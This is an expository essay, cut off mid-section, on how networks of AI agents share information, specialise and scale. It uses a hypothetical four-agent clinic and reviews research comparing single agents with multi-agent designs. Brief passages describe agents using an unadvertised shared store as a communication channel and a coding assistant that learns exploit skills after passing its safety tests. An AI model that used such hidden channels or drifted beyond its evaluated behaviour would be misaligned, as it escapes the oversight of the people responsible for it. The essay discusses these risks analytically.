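# Networks of AI models: how they share information, specialise and grow

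## What a network of AI models consists of

A network of AI models is a group of AI systems that pass information to one another while they work, usually on a common task. Researchers mostly call it a multi-agent system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) traces the field to work on distributed problem solving in the 1980s. The members are now usually language models, which are large neural networks that produce text piece by piece. Companies use these networks to write software, analyse data and answer customers. The people who build them disagree about how much the members should share and whom each member should serve.

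### Models, instances and agents

A model is a trained neural network. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine what output it produces from a given input. An operator can run many copies of a model at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Instances of one model have identical weights, but each has its own context, which is the text and data it can use to produce its next output. The context contains the instance's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents someone has supplied.

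*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on lasting memory in AI systems, ranks the context as the most short-lived place to keep information, because it resets between sessions. The survey also cites experiments in which models made poor use of facts in the middle of a long context, which makes the context less dependable.

An instance becomes an agent when someone gives it a task and tools, and often a memory that outlasts the session, so that it can act over many steps. A tool is software that the model can call, such as a search engine or a database. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's context. Some researchers define agents more broadly. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count a language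 model as an agent if its prompt gives it a role.

Two agents can run on the same model and still have different information, because their contexts differ. Training gave both the same general knowledge, such as how a common drug works, but the result of a blood test finished this morning has to enter through the context. In a software team that Shen and colleagues built, an agent acting as project manager received the full product description and split it into tickets, which it assigned to coding agents. In the consultancy they built, agents emailed the others on their contact lists, so what an agent learned from other agents depended on which of them had it on their lists.

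Much of this unevenness is deliberate. Roitman advises designers to pass a helper agent only what it needs for its task, since a short context is cheaper and faster and leaks less information. Some of the unevenness is accidental and comes from timing. In the running example in Roitman's book, a system that monitors a patient's blood glucose, two agents could act on different readings because the patient's state changed between calls. The system avoids this by taking a snapshot at the start and giving it to every agent.

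Instances of the same model can also differ in their permissions. Ding and colleagues count access tokens and device grants as part of an agent's lasting state, separate from its memory. An instance needs a password to the pharmacy database to look up the stock, however capable the model is.

### Four ways for information to pass

Most networks use **text messages**. The sender produces a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the receiver adds them to its context and processes them from the beginning. The message contains none of the sender's internal computation. Anyone with access to it can read it, including people and models from other makers. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) considers this the great advantage of text, because the messages also serve as an audit log. A message lasts as long as the receiver's context, unless someone stores it. Protocols, the agreed formats agents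 use to find each other and hand over tasks, mostly leave storage to the agents. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) reports that lasting storage is not an essential aim of protocols, though a few provide it.

Agents can also write records to a **shared store**, such as a database, a folder of files or a common document. Every agent with permission to read the store can read a record, including agents created after it was written. The record stays until someone deletes or overwrites it, and copies may survive even then. Ding and colleagues point out that a retraction has to reach everything that other agents have derived from the record, and they found little work that tests whether it does.

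The design comes from the blackboard systems of the 1970s. The earliest was Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program that Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, says was developed between 1971 and 1976. Its parts were independent programs, such as one for recognising words and another for parsing phrases. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* how these programs communicated through a global database, the blackboard. Any program could post a guess there or revise an existing one, and each change could trigger other programs.

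A modern shared folder is a blackboard in this sense only if the system also has a scheduler like Hearsay-II's, which picked the next program to run according to the state of the partial solution. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) reserves the comparison for such systems. A store can still work as a communication channel without anyone intending it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents had access to a scratch store that nobody had presented to them as shared, and they found and used each other's results within 20 steps. The task made this easier by naming the variables to look up, and the experiment leaves open whether agents ever write in order to be read. Even so, the paper's advice seems right that any cache or scratch directory several agents can reach should be treated as a communication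 channel, and separated per agent where sharing is unwanted.

In an **internal-state message**, the sender skips text and hands over some of the numbers its network computed while processing its context. These are usually the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that a language model keeps so that it doesn't have to reread everything for each new token. The receiver then carries on as if it had done the computation itself. According to *KVMARK* (2026), the receiver's network can use the cache as it is when the agents share one architecture. Between different models, the cache has to be translated. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes one method, which projects the sender's cache into the receiver's. People cannot read these messages without special tools. The builder needs access to both models' internals, which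 in practice has meant using models with public weights, as Liu notes. The message lasts while the receiver keeps it in working memory, normally for the length of the task, though an operator can save a cache to disk.

Finally, an operator can **change the weights**. If agents have learned something useful, the operator can train the model further on records of their work, and every instance that runs on the new weights benefits. The training changes a great many numbers, either across the whole model or in a small add-on. Some recent systems update such add-ons in the middle of a task. Nobody can read a new fact directly from the weights, because it isn't stored in one identifiable place. It stays until the operator replaces the weights, and removing a single item is very hard. None of the weight-updating systems that Ding and colleagues reviewed could trace a behaviour to the update that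 caused it and reverse that update without repeating the training.

### Access and audience

Agents in a network can specialise by access, which means they can use different data, tools or other resources, such as a budget. They can also specialise by audience, which means they serve or talk to different people or groups. A job title in a prompt ("you are a cost analyst") does not by itself give an agent either kind of specialisation, since an identical instance could receive the same title and do the same work.

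*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), a proposal for linking the AI assistants of a company's employees, gives an example of specialisation by audience. Alice is struggling with a login system and asks her assistant for help. The assistant queries the store of Bob's recorded work, finds the reasoning he wrote down when he solved the same problem three months earlier, and gives it to Alice under his name, though the two have never talked about it. Alice's assistant and Bob's could be the same model. They differ because each works for one person, which also affects what each can access. An assistant has its own user's accumulated notes at hand, but can use another person's only within the limits that person has set.

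An agent can specialise in the data it reads, the customer it serves, or both, and many do both. Ten agents may read the same public database but each serve a different customer. Agents that read different databases may also all serve the same customer.

### A clinic with four agents

A hypothetical clinic runs four agents on the same model. Someone asks whether a patient can start her planned treatment on Tuesday. The model's training covered the general rules for the drug: patients with weak kidneys need a lower dose, a doctor must supervise the first dose, and one common painkiller must be out of the body for two full days beforehand. All four agents therefore know the rules, but the details of this patient's case are scattered among them.

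| Agent | What it can reach | Whom it serves | The fact it holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records agent | Patient files | The clinic's staff | Her latest kidney test calls for the reduced dose |
| Pharmacy agent | Stock database | The clinic's staff | The standard dose is out of stock until Thursday; the reduced dose is on the shelf |
| Doctors' agent | The doctors' calendars and messages | The doctors | The supervising doctor is free on Tuesday, but only after two o'clock |
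| Patients' agent | Its own conversations with patients | The patients | She has been taking the painkiller without telling the doctor, and took the last one on Saturday |

The answer is yes, on Tuesday after two, at the reduced dose. No agent can work that out from its own fact alone. A pharmacy agent that assumed the standard dose would say Thursday. If the patient had taken her last painkiller on Monday, the other three agents could agree on Tuesday and be dangerously wrong. The records and pharmacy agents are specialists mainly by access. The doctors' and patients' agents are specialists by audience, and as a result they also hold information the others cannot see, including a fact that the patient chose not to tell her doctor.

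Whether the four facts meet depends partly on the network's topology, the pattern of who can send information to whom.

In a **mesh**, every agent can message every other agent. The number of pairs among *n* agents is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so four agents make six pairs, and a hospital with 40 agents would have 780. Roitman says a mesh can survive the loss of any one member, but warns that it is hard to debug because no single place shows how a decision was made. In the clinic, the patients' agent might tell the records agent about the painkiller while the doctors' agent, which has to book the appointment, never receives that information.

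In a **hub-and-spoke** network, information goes through a coordinator, an agent that divides up the task and combines the results. The clinic would add a fifth agent, which collects information from the other four and then decides. This takes four links instead of six, and anyone checking the decision knows where to look. Roitman's glucose system has a coordinator because auditing is important in medicine. The drawback is that the whole network depends on one agent. If it misreads the kidney result, the others have no chance to notice, and its context has to hold everything the decision requires. Larger networks often stack coordinators into a **tree**, in which a top agent delegates to managers and the managers delegate to workers.

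In a **shared-store** network, each agent writes its fact on the patient's page instead of sending it to the other agents, and any agent with access can read all four facts. The network then needs a way to decide when the page is complete. A system in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) has a "decider" agent, which checks whether the entries on the board are enough for a final answer and stops the discussion if they are. The clinic would also have to decide who may read the line about the painkiller.

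Agents can also form a **chain**, in which each works on the previous agent's output. Real networks mix these patterns. In Shen and colleagues' software team, a manager assigned the tickets, all the coders had access to a shared codebase, and coders approved each other's work.

### Four views of how to build one

Some would make the members copies of a single model that share nearly everything, so that whatever one of the clinic's agents learns, the others learn too. Others doubt that the clinic needs a network, because a single agent with the records, stock, calendars and conversations in one context would already have all the information. Those who favour specialists would keep the records agent and the pharmacy agent separate, each with its own data and tools, and have them exchange requests and results. Others would give every person or group their own agent, which passes on only what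 they allow. Sundaresan's proposal is of this type, with a central server that stores directions for finding knowledge but not the knowledge itself.

These views lead to different predictions about the clinic. Would four agents that hold one fact each combine them, or would they settle on Tuesday before anyone mentions the painkiller? Would they do better by exchanging internal states than by writing to each other? If all four began with the same access and instructions, would they develop lasting specialities? Can the patients' agent tell the others enough to keep the treatment safe without telling the doctor something the patient wanted to keep private? If the clinic grew into a hospital with hundreds of agents, how would the cost and accuracy of its decisions change, and would the whole network behave as well as each agent does alone?

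## The case for copies that share nearly everything

An operator can copy a trained model with everything it has learned, whereas a new doctor spends years learning what her older colleagues know, and much of their knowledge is lost when they retire. Some people conclude that a network should consist of copies that pool nearly everything they learn, since it would be wasteful for a thousand agents to learn the same job separately.

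The fullest statement of this view is *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. He is openly speculating, and gives only a 25% chance that he has roughly described how such firms will work.

### A firm made of copies

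Hiring and training limit how fast a company can grow today. In Patel's firm, training an expert costs the same whether the firm runs one copy or ten thousand, so it can afford to train its experts very deeply. It can also copy a whole team that has worked well together. His running example is Google, where copies of an AI version of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies would all follow one plan, and Patel thinks this would end the problem of employees who pursue goals other than the company's profit.

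Patel imagines a large central model, "mega-Sundar", that keeps producing smaller copies for particular jobs and taking back what they learn. It could read their summaries, receive their internal states or take direct edits to its weights. He expects almost no miscommunication between copies that exchange internal states, but adds in a note that discrete messages may be worth keeping because writing them forces the sender to work out what matters.

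The copies would differ in skill but share most of their facts. Complex skills seem to take up many of a model's parameters (its weights), so a copy working as a data-centre technician and one working as a negotiator would each have their own parameters for those skills. Facts take up far fewer. Patel points out that Llama-7B, a small model with seven billion parameters, already contains more information about both particle physics and blocked drains than any non-expert has. If a human-level model needs more than a trillion parameters, seven billion is less than 1% of it, so there is little reason to leave most known facts out of any copy.

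I find no fault with that arithmetic for facts that were public when training ended, but the clinic's problem was of another kind.

 

Copies that pooled their learning every night could all discover that it helps to ask about painkillers before booking a treatment. They would still need a message or a shared record to find out that a particular patient took one on Saturday.

### Averaging the weights

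One way to combine what copies have learned is to average the changes in their weights. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how federated learning does this. Many devices hold the same model. Each trains its copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into an updated model. The data never leaves the device. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists sharing averaged updates among the advantages digital minds have over biological ones, provided the copies are alike.

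A toy example shows what averaging keeps and loses. Two copies of a small model book appointments, one at clinic A and the other at clinic B. Clinic A does blood tests but no X-rays, and clinic B does the reverse. Three of the model's weights each set the minutes allowed for one kind of appointment. In every round, each copy trains until its weights fit its own clinic, and the server then averages the two copies' weights.

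| Appointment | Starting weight | Copy A learns | Copy B learns | First average | After many rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood test | 10 | 14 | 10 (sees none) | 12 | 14 |
| X-ray | 10 | 10 (sees none) | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| First visit | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The first average contains only half of what copy A learned about blood tests, because copy B's number stayed at 10. In the next round both start from 12, copy A returns to 14, and the average rises to 13. The round after that brings it to 13.5, so the copies do come to share what A learned, but slowly. With a thousand copies, only one of which saw blood tests, the first round would have moved the weight by 0.004 minutes.

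Averaging never gets the length of first visits right. One clinic needs 30 minutes and the other needs 10, so the average stays at the original 20, which is wrong for both. More rounds don't help, because the two copies change the weight by equal amounts in opposite directions. Worse, the merged weight looks the same as if neither copy had learned anything, so it gives no sign that they disagree. The disagreement would be even harder to detect in a real model.

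Defenders of sharing can answer that copies don't have to merge everything. Soltoggio and colleagues review systems that divide a network into a common part and small parts for particular tasks. In one of them, agents request masks from each other, which are patterns that pick out the region of the network suited to a task. This only works if the agents have the same underlying network. There also has to be a way to tell whether the two clinics really differ or copy B has learned a bad habit.

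### Distilling experience into one model

In distillation, one model (the student) trains to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation features heavily in Patel's later essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which discusses how agents could keep what they learn at work. Leaving everything they learn in the context would take too much memory. Patel calculates that the key-value cache of Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, grows by 320 kilobytes per token, or 320 gigabytes per million tokens.

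The method he favours uses one instance of a model to train another. Suppose an agent has spent a week at the clinic and learned that the doctors never start a new drug after four o'clock. A fresh instance of the same model doesn't know this. The operator gives the fresh instance a booking task and lets it write an answer. At each token of that answer, the operator compares the probabilities that the two instances give to the possible next words. If the experienced instance gives "two" a probability of 90% and the fresh one 30%, training adjusts the fresh instance's weights to narrow the gap. After enough such tasks, the model acts as if it remembered the week. Nobody has to score the answers, and every token provides some guidance.

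The same procedure could combine many agents, with each one teaching a single student about its own workplace. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the idea of agents that go out to work and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind model", which distils it in batches. Distillation handles the first visits better than averaging does, because the student can learn 30 minutes for one clinic and 10 for the other if the training examples name the clinic. It can also work between models of different designs. However, the student needs example cases, which may contain private data, though Soltoggio and colleagues cite methods that use synthetic cases instead.

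One practical difficulty is that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, and the teacher's guidance loses its value. Patel mentions that the teacher could repair this by rewriting the attempt from the mistake onwards. Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, a talk to AI engineers, names this divergence as a problem in long runs of tool calls, along with hints that leak from teacher to student.

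A bigger difficulty is how much data weight updates need. Cursor Tab, a model that suggests code edits, learns from its users, but it learns the same thing from all of them (which edits people accept) and has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from. Patel, who wrote the 2025 essay, has not yet seen a model learn different things for different users this way. He also doubts that a shared training run can capture how one particular organisation works. That seems to me the most damaging point against the essay.

 

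A central model could learn what its copies' jobs have in common long before it learns what is specific to each. Patel still expects progress. He imagines an agent at the end of 2027 that works beside someone for a week and, after a thumbs-up, sends its lessons back to the base model. In December 2025, though, he thought AI might take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

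### Reusing other agents' work

Agents can also share experience without changing their weights, by keeping records of what they did. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, built a common store of these records for 34 different language models. When an agent completes a task, the system splits the record of its actions into five-step pieces and files each piece under the situation in which it began: the task, the preceding steps and what the agent could see. Another agent in a similar situation can then look up what a successful agent did next.

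A separate model decides at each step whether to search. The search finds the 20 closest pieces, and a ranking program chooses one. Kim and colleagues trained the ranking program on runs of the same agent with and without a given piece, so that it would favour pieces that had helped over pieces that merely looked similar.

They tested the store on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only world, and on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. On ALFWorld, agents without the store completed 47% of the 274 test tasks. Simple retrieval raised this to 55%, and the best ranker to 64%, while the average number of steps fell from 11.8 to 10.3. On WebArena, success rose only from 18% to 20%, about two more tasks out of 88, and no ranker improved on that, although agents needed fewer steps.

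Some of the benefit probably comes from familiar surroundings, since the test tasks could share room layouts or websites with the tasks used to build the store. When Kim and colleagues let agents retrieve only from other types of task, ALFWorld success was still 60%. On the 47 WebArena tasks in this comparison, success was 19%, compared with 30% when agents could search the whole store. Household routines seem to carry over to new tasks better than web routines do.

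The experiment supports pooling experience, but it is not evidence that the members should be copies. Agents gained from the records of weaker models as well as stronger ones. Three sources supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld store, but almost a third of what agents retrieved came from the other 31. A store filled by copies of one model might have been less useful, but the experiment did not test one.

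### Errors and owners

If a central model learns a bad lesson, every copy gets it at the next update. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting those flaws. If copies pooled their learning, that skill would also reach copies that had never spoken to a security researcher.

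Sharing spreads warnings just as fast. Soltoggio and colleagues describe agents that add their catastrophic actions to a common dataset so that others need not repeat them. In a statement from Loughborough University, the researchers accept that harmful knowledge could spread quickly, but reply that each unit in their collective keeps its own objectives and independence. Patel can't give that answer, because his copies all work from a single plan. Instead, he relies on financial losses as an outside check on a firm's internal planning. But losses may take a long time to appear, and every copy would be making the same mistake in the meantime. Patel also expects shareholders to know almost nothing about what their AI managers are doing.

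Records are easier to correct than weights, but they are not safe by default. Kim and colleagues' store accepts only successful runs but has no defence against a contributor who submits malicious ones.

Patel doesn't expect rival firms to share their models. Tesla, for example, has no reason to give General Motors its self-driving model. In his view, once anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's trained models and data become its most valuable property, so the copies in his network share only within a firm. He does expect firms to grow, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist to avoid the cost of arranging every piece of work on the open market. If copies can coordinate at almost no cost, a firm can do more of its work internally. Separate owners can share in a more limited way through federated learning, which medical institutions have used to train models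 together without exchanging their data.

### A million agents

Genewein and colleagues think a very large group of copies could have an unusually flat structure. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because each person can take in only so much information, but an AI chief executive with enough bandwidth could communicate with every worker directly. The futures they consider include a collective of very many similar agents that constantly share knowledge, which they compare to the Borg in *Star Trek*, and a market of highly varied specialists. They leave open whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve more together than the same models working in parallel, and note that much of the gain in today's groups comes from parallel work. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay of August 2026, Patel allows that AIs with different experience could become truly different from one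 another.

In Patel's earlier picture, a network of a million agents has one very large model at its centre. He guesses that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on running it. The firm also runs a million cheaper copies, each trained for its job, starting them when there is work and stopping them when there is none. The copies know mostly the same facts and send what they learn back to the central model in batches. Few of those lessons would be new. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. By that stage, the firm would be adding copies almost entirely for their work rather than for what they learn.

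## The case for one model with the whole context

A firm that adds copies of a model to get more work done still has to divide the work among them, and each copy then has only its own part to work from. Some builders would instead have a single agent read all four of the clinic's facts in one context.

### Conflicting decisions

The best-known version of this argument comes from Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), he imagines a coordinator that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It assigns the background to one helper agent and the bird to another. The first mistakenly draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The coordinator then has to combine the two.

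Giving both helpers the original request doesn't solve this. The request usually comes out of a long conversation, and the coordinator has read files and made choices that aren't in the request. Yan's first rule is therefore to share an agent's full history instead of individual messages.

Helpers that work at the same time can still clash, because each makes small choices that nobody specified, such as the drawing style, without seeing what the others chose. Yan's second rule is therefore that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. The simplest way to follow both rules is to have one agent do the whole task in one context. For very long tasks, he suggested adding a model that compresses the history, though he admitted that this is hard to get right and that even a compressed history eventually gets too long. Human engineers would resolve their differences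 by talking, but he didn't think the agents of 2025 could do that reliably.

Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents* (2026), Yan reported that Cognition was running networks of its own. In one, an agent writes code and a second agent reviews it. According to Cognition's figures for its own product, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, and about 58% of the bugs are severe. Reviews worked best when the reviewer started with none of the writer's history, which is an exception to Yan's first rule. Yan thinks the missing history helps partly because the reviewer has to work backwards from the code, so it can question instructions that the writer had accepted, and partly because models make better decisions when their context is short.

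Devin can now manage other Devins on large jobs. Cognition had to correct managers whose orders were too detailed or relied on information the other agents didn't have. Yan still recommends that only one agent do the writing while the others advise, and he regards swarms of freely negotiating agents as mostly a distraction.

### What a message can carry

jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone. Information theory has an exact version of that comparison, called the data processing inequality. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to networks of agents. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context, and *M* a message that an agent computes from *C*. Then

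*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I*(*Y*; *C*) is the mutual information between the answer and the context, which measures in bits how much knowing *C* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. An agent can't add information about the answer that wasn't already in the context, no matter how cleverly it writes the message.

The same holds for error rates. Suppose someone decides by applying a rule to the message alone. A person with the full context could write the same message herself, apply the same rule and be right just as often. She might also find a better rule that uses details the message left out.

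Suppose the clinic has settled everything about Tuesday's treatment except the painkiller. The patients' agent has the date of the patient's last dose. The booking agent can only narrow it down to Friday, Saturday, Sunday or Monday, all equally likely. Tuesday is safe if the last dose was on Friday or Saturday, so the booking agent starts with a 50% chance that Tuesday is safe, which is one bit of uncertainty.

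| What the booking agent receives | Information about Tuesday | Lowest possible error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole conversation | 1 bit | 0% |
| The day of the last dose | 1 bit | 0% |
| Only whether the last dose was before Monday | 0.31 bits | 25% |
| Only that she has stopped taking it | 0 bits | 50% |

A short message can keep everything that matters, but only if the sender knows what the receiver needs. If the receiver needs only the day a patient stopped taking another medicine, "Saturday" is as good as the whole conversation. An agent asked whether she was taking any other medicine might reply that she had stopped, which would be true but wouldn't help because it leaves out the day.

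The inequality compares a message with the context it came from. Agents with different facts can still gain by talking, since the pharmacy agent's message can contain something the doctors' agent didn't know. For the clinic, the inequality implies that one reader with all four contexts could do at least as well as four readers who exchange messages. This assumes that the reader uses a long context as well as a short one, which Tran and Kiela call perfect context utilization. It also assumes that the reader is allowed to see all four contexts.

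When every agent has the same context, messages cannot add any information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, points out that messages might still help, because real models don't extract all the information from a context at once and a debate gives them more computation. Only experiments can show whether a single agent would make better use of that computation.

### One agent against several on the same budget

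Tran and Kiela ran such experiments on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require connecting several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared one agent with five multi-agent designs, and gave each system the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model produces while reasoning towards an answer. In one design, the chain, a planner split the question into steps and each worker passed its result to the next. In another, the debate, two agents answered and criticised each other before a final step chose the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the models and both sets of questions.

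| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A hundred tokens leave no room for useful reasoning, so the first row means little. At larger budgets the single agent leads, but its lead over debate shrinks from three points at 1,000 tokens to less than one at 5,000. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored 47.0% at 5,000 tokens, against 45.5% for the better of two single-agent prompts. The single agent used far fewer tokens than the cap allowed, so the fairest reading is that it did about as well with fewer tokens. All the designs started from the same question and context and differed in how they divided up the reasoning, so the experiment did not test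 the clinic's problem, which is that its facts are in different places.

Many earlier studies made networks look better by comparing them with a single answer from a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies to see how much their results depended on that choice. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion lowered the group's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

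Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 318 comparisons that included both a single answer and a vote over several answers. The network beat the single answer in 123 of them, but did no better than the vote in 53 of those 123. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, giving each copy part of the evidence and having them debate the answer. They were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Copies of a stronger model might pool their evidence much better.

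### When the context is too long

Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when a model can't use its context properly, by replacing some of the tokens in Qwen3-30B's context with random ones. The single agent still beat the chain when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, so a longer context didn't by itself favour the chain.

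Length mattered much more in a bookkeeping test. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to keep a running balance for a list of transactions. Each transaction added about 400 tokens, and some referred back to amounts from several steps earlier. In one setup, a single agent kept the whole history in its context. In the other, a relay, a new agent took over after every five transactions with a short note from the previous one.

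The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was above 36,000. It reached the right final balance 49% of the time on lists of 20 transactions, compared with 64% for the relay. The figures were 4% and 18% at 50 transactions, and 0% and 10% at 100. Each system had the same token allowance per step, although the relay spent extra tokens on its notes.

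Anchan and Sen explain this as a trade-off between the cost of a long context and the cost of handing over. They measure the loss at a step as minus the logarithm of its chance of success. In their simplest case, a fresh agent takes every step and each extra token of context adds a fixed amount λ to the loss. The relay then wins on tasks longer than

2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*) steps

where *h* is the loss from one handover, *s* the length of the note in tokens, and *k* the number of tokens each step adds. With their illustrative values (*h* = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, *s* = 300, *k* = 400), this comes to 21.5, so one agent is better on tasks of up to 21 steps. If λ were zero, because the model read long contexts perfectly, the relay would never win.

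This result is mostly consistent with the case for one model, because only one agent in the relay works at a time and its notes resemble the compressed history that Yan recommended in 2025.

Anchan and Sen cite a result from Jwalapuram and colleagues that is harder to reconcile with the case for one model. The task involved investors' transactions scattered through long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered several times and took a vote. A network designed by experts, with separate agents for each investor, scored 96.5 and cost only 16% more. The gain seems to depend on dividing the work well, because networks assembled automatically by software gained at most 6.6 points.

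A well-run discussion among agents with partial evidence may even beat agents that all have the full evidence. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a controller that chooses which agent speaks next and what it should do, such as challenge the leading answer or offer a new fact. Each agent had one private clue. Across tests with 12 models, these steered discussions were sometimes more accurate than a baseline in which every agent had all the clues. Extra computation may explain part of the gain, since the controller tries out the possible next moves before picking one.

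### Searching in parallel

Networks have a clearer advantage when the parts of a job don't depend on each other. The AI company Anthropic described one such network in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published the day after Yan's first essay. A lead agent sends out several others to research different aspects of a question at once. Each has its own context and passes only its most important findings back to the lead agent. Yan's objection is much weaker here, because two agents reading different websites don't have to agree on a drawing style.

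According to a summary by the software company ZenML, a network with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. The network used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using more tokens, and the result isn't directly comparable with Tran and Kiela's because the budgets weren't equal. The result also dates from mid-2025, and the models are now old. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* adds that the design works less well for tightly connected tasks such as coding, which fits what Yan found.

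### What better models would change

People who favour a single agent expect long contexts to become less of a problem. In an undated customer story for Anthropic, Cognition says that models before the current generation produced worse output over long contexts. Marketing material is weak evidence, but Anchan and Sen make the same prediction on other grounds. In their example, halving λ would raise the crossover from 21.5 steps to 41.5. Tran and Kiela tested successive versions of Gemini without a token cap. Stronger models improved both designs, but never made the chain consistently better than the single agent.

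But better models should also write better notes, which would lower *h*. If *h* fell faster than λ, the relay would start to outperform the single agent on shorter tasks. Yan expected in 2025 that agents would learn to talk to each other as a by-product of learning to talk to people, and by 2026 he thought models had become much better at summarising their context for others. A single agent can also use many more tokens, even if it reads perfectly. At 100 transactions, Anchan and Sen's single agent processed 2 million input tokens per list, ten times as many as the relay, because it reread its whole history at every step.

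This view still allows separate agents for searches that make no changes, for review with a fresh context, and for jobs too big for any one context. The clinic's case is none of these, because its four facts would fit in a short paragraph. It would need a separate agent only if the patient refused to let the doctor's side read her conversations, and a better model would not remove that need.

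## The case for specialists with separate access

An agent that reads all four of the clinic's facts needs access to every system that holds them. If someone tricks that agent, or it makes a serious mistake, the damage can reach all of those systems. Alternatively, many agents can each do a limited job with their own data and tools, and connect through open protocols that any company can use. Some researchers expect such a network to become more capable than any of its members.

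### Bidding for work

The idea is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) considers a network of computers in which none has enough information to solve the whole problem. The computers share no memory, unlike the parts of Hearsay-II, and none is in charge. A computer with a task has to find a suitable idle computer, while idle computers look for suitable tasks, which Smith called the connection problem.

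His solution resembles the way companies award contracts. A computer with a task becomes its manager and sends out an announcement that briefly describes the task, states who may bid and what a bid should contain, and sets a deadline. Idle computers compare the announcements they have received, and each bids on the one that suits it best. The manager chooses a bid and sends the winner the data it needs, and the winner returns the result. The winner can also split its task and award smaller contracts to other computers.

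Smith simulated a network of sensors that feed a map of road traffic. Its managers can process signals but have no sensors. Each sensor communicates most easily with the nearest manager, but each manager needs different types of sensor spread across its area. The sensors choose where to bid and the managers choose among the bids, so the assignments reflect both considerations without anyone having to collect the information in one place.

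No single failure can stop the whole network. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the task again, and a new computer can join by listening and bidding. But negotiation takes many messages, so Smith thought the method was best suited to large tasks that don't depend much on each other. He also let managers skip the bidding when they already knew the right contractor. The clinic would usually skip it, since only one of its agents can open the stock database.

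### Services instead of one general agent

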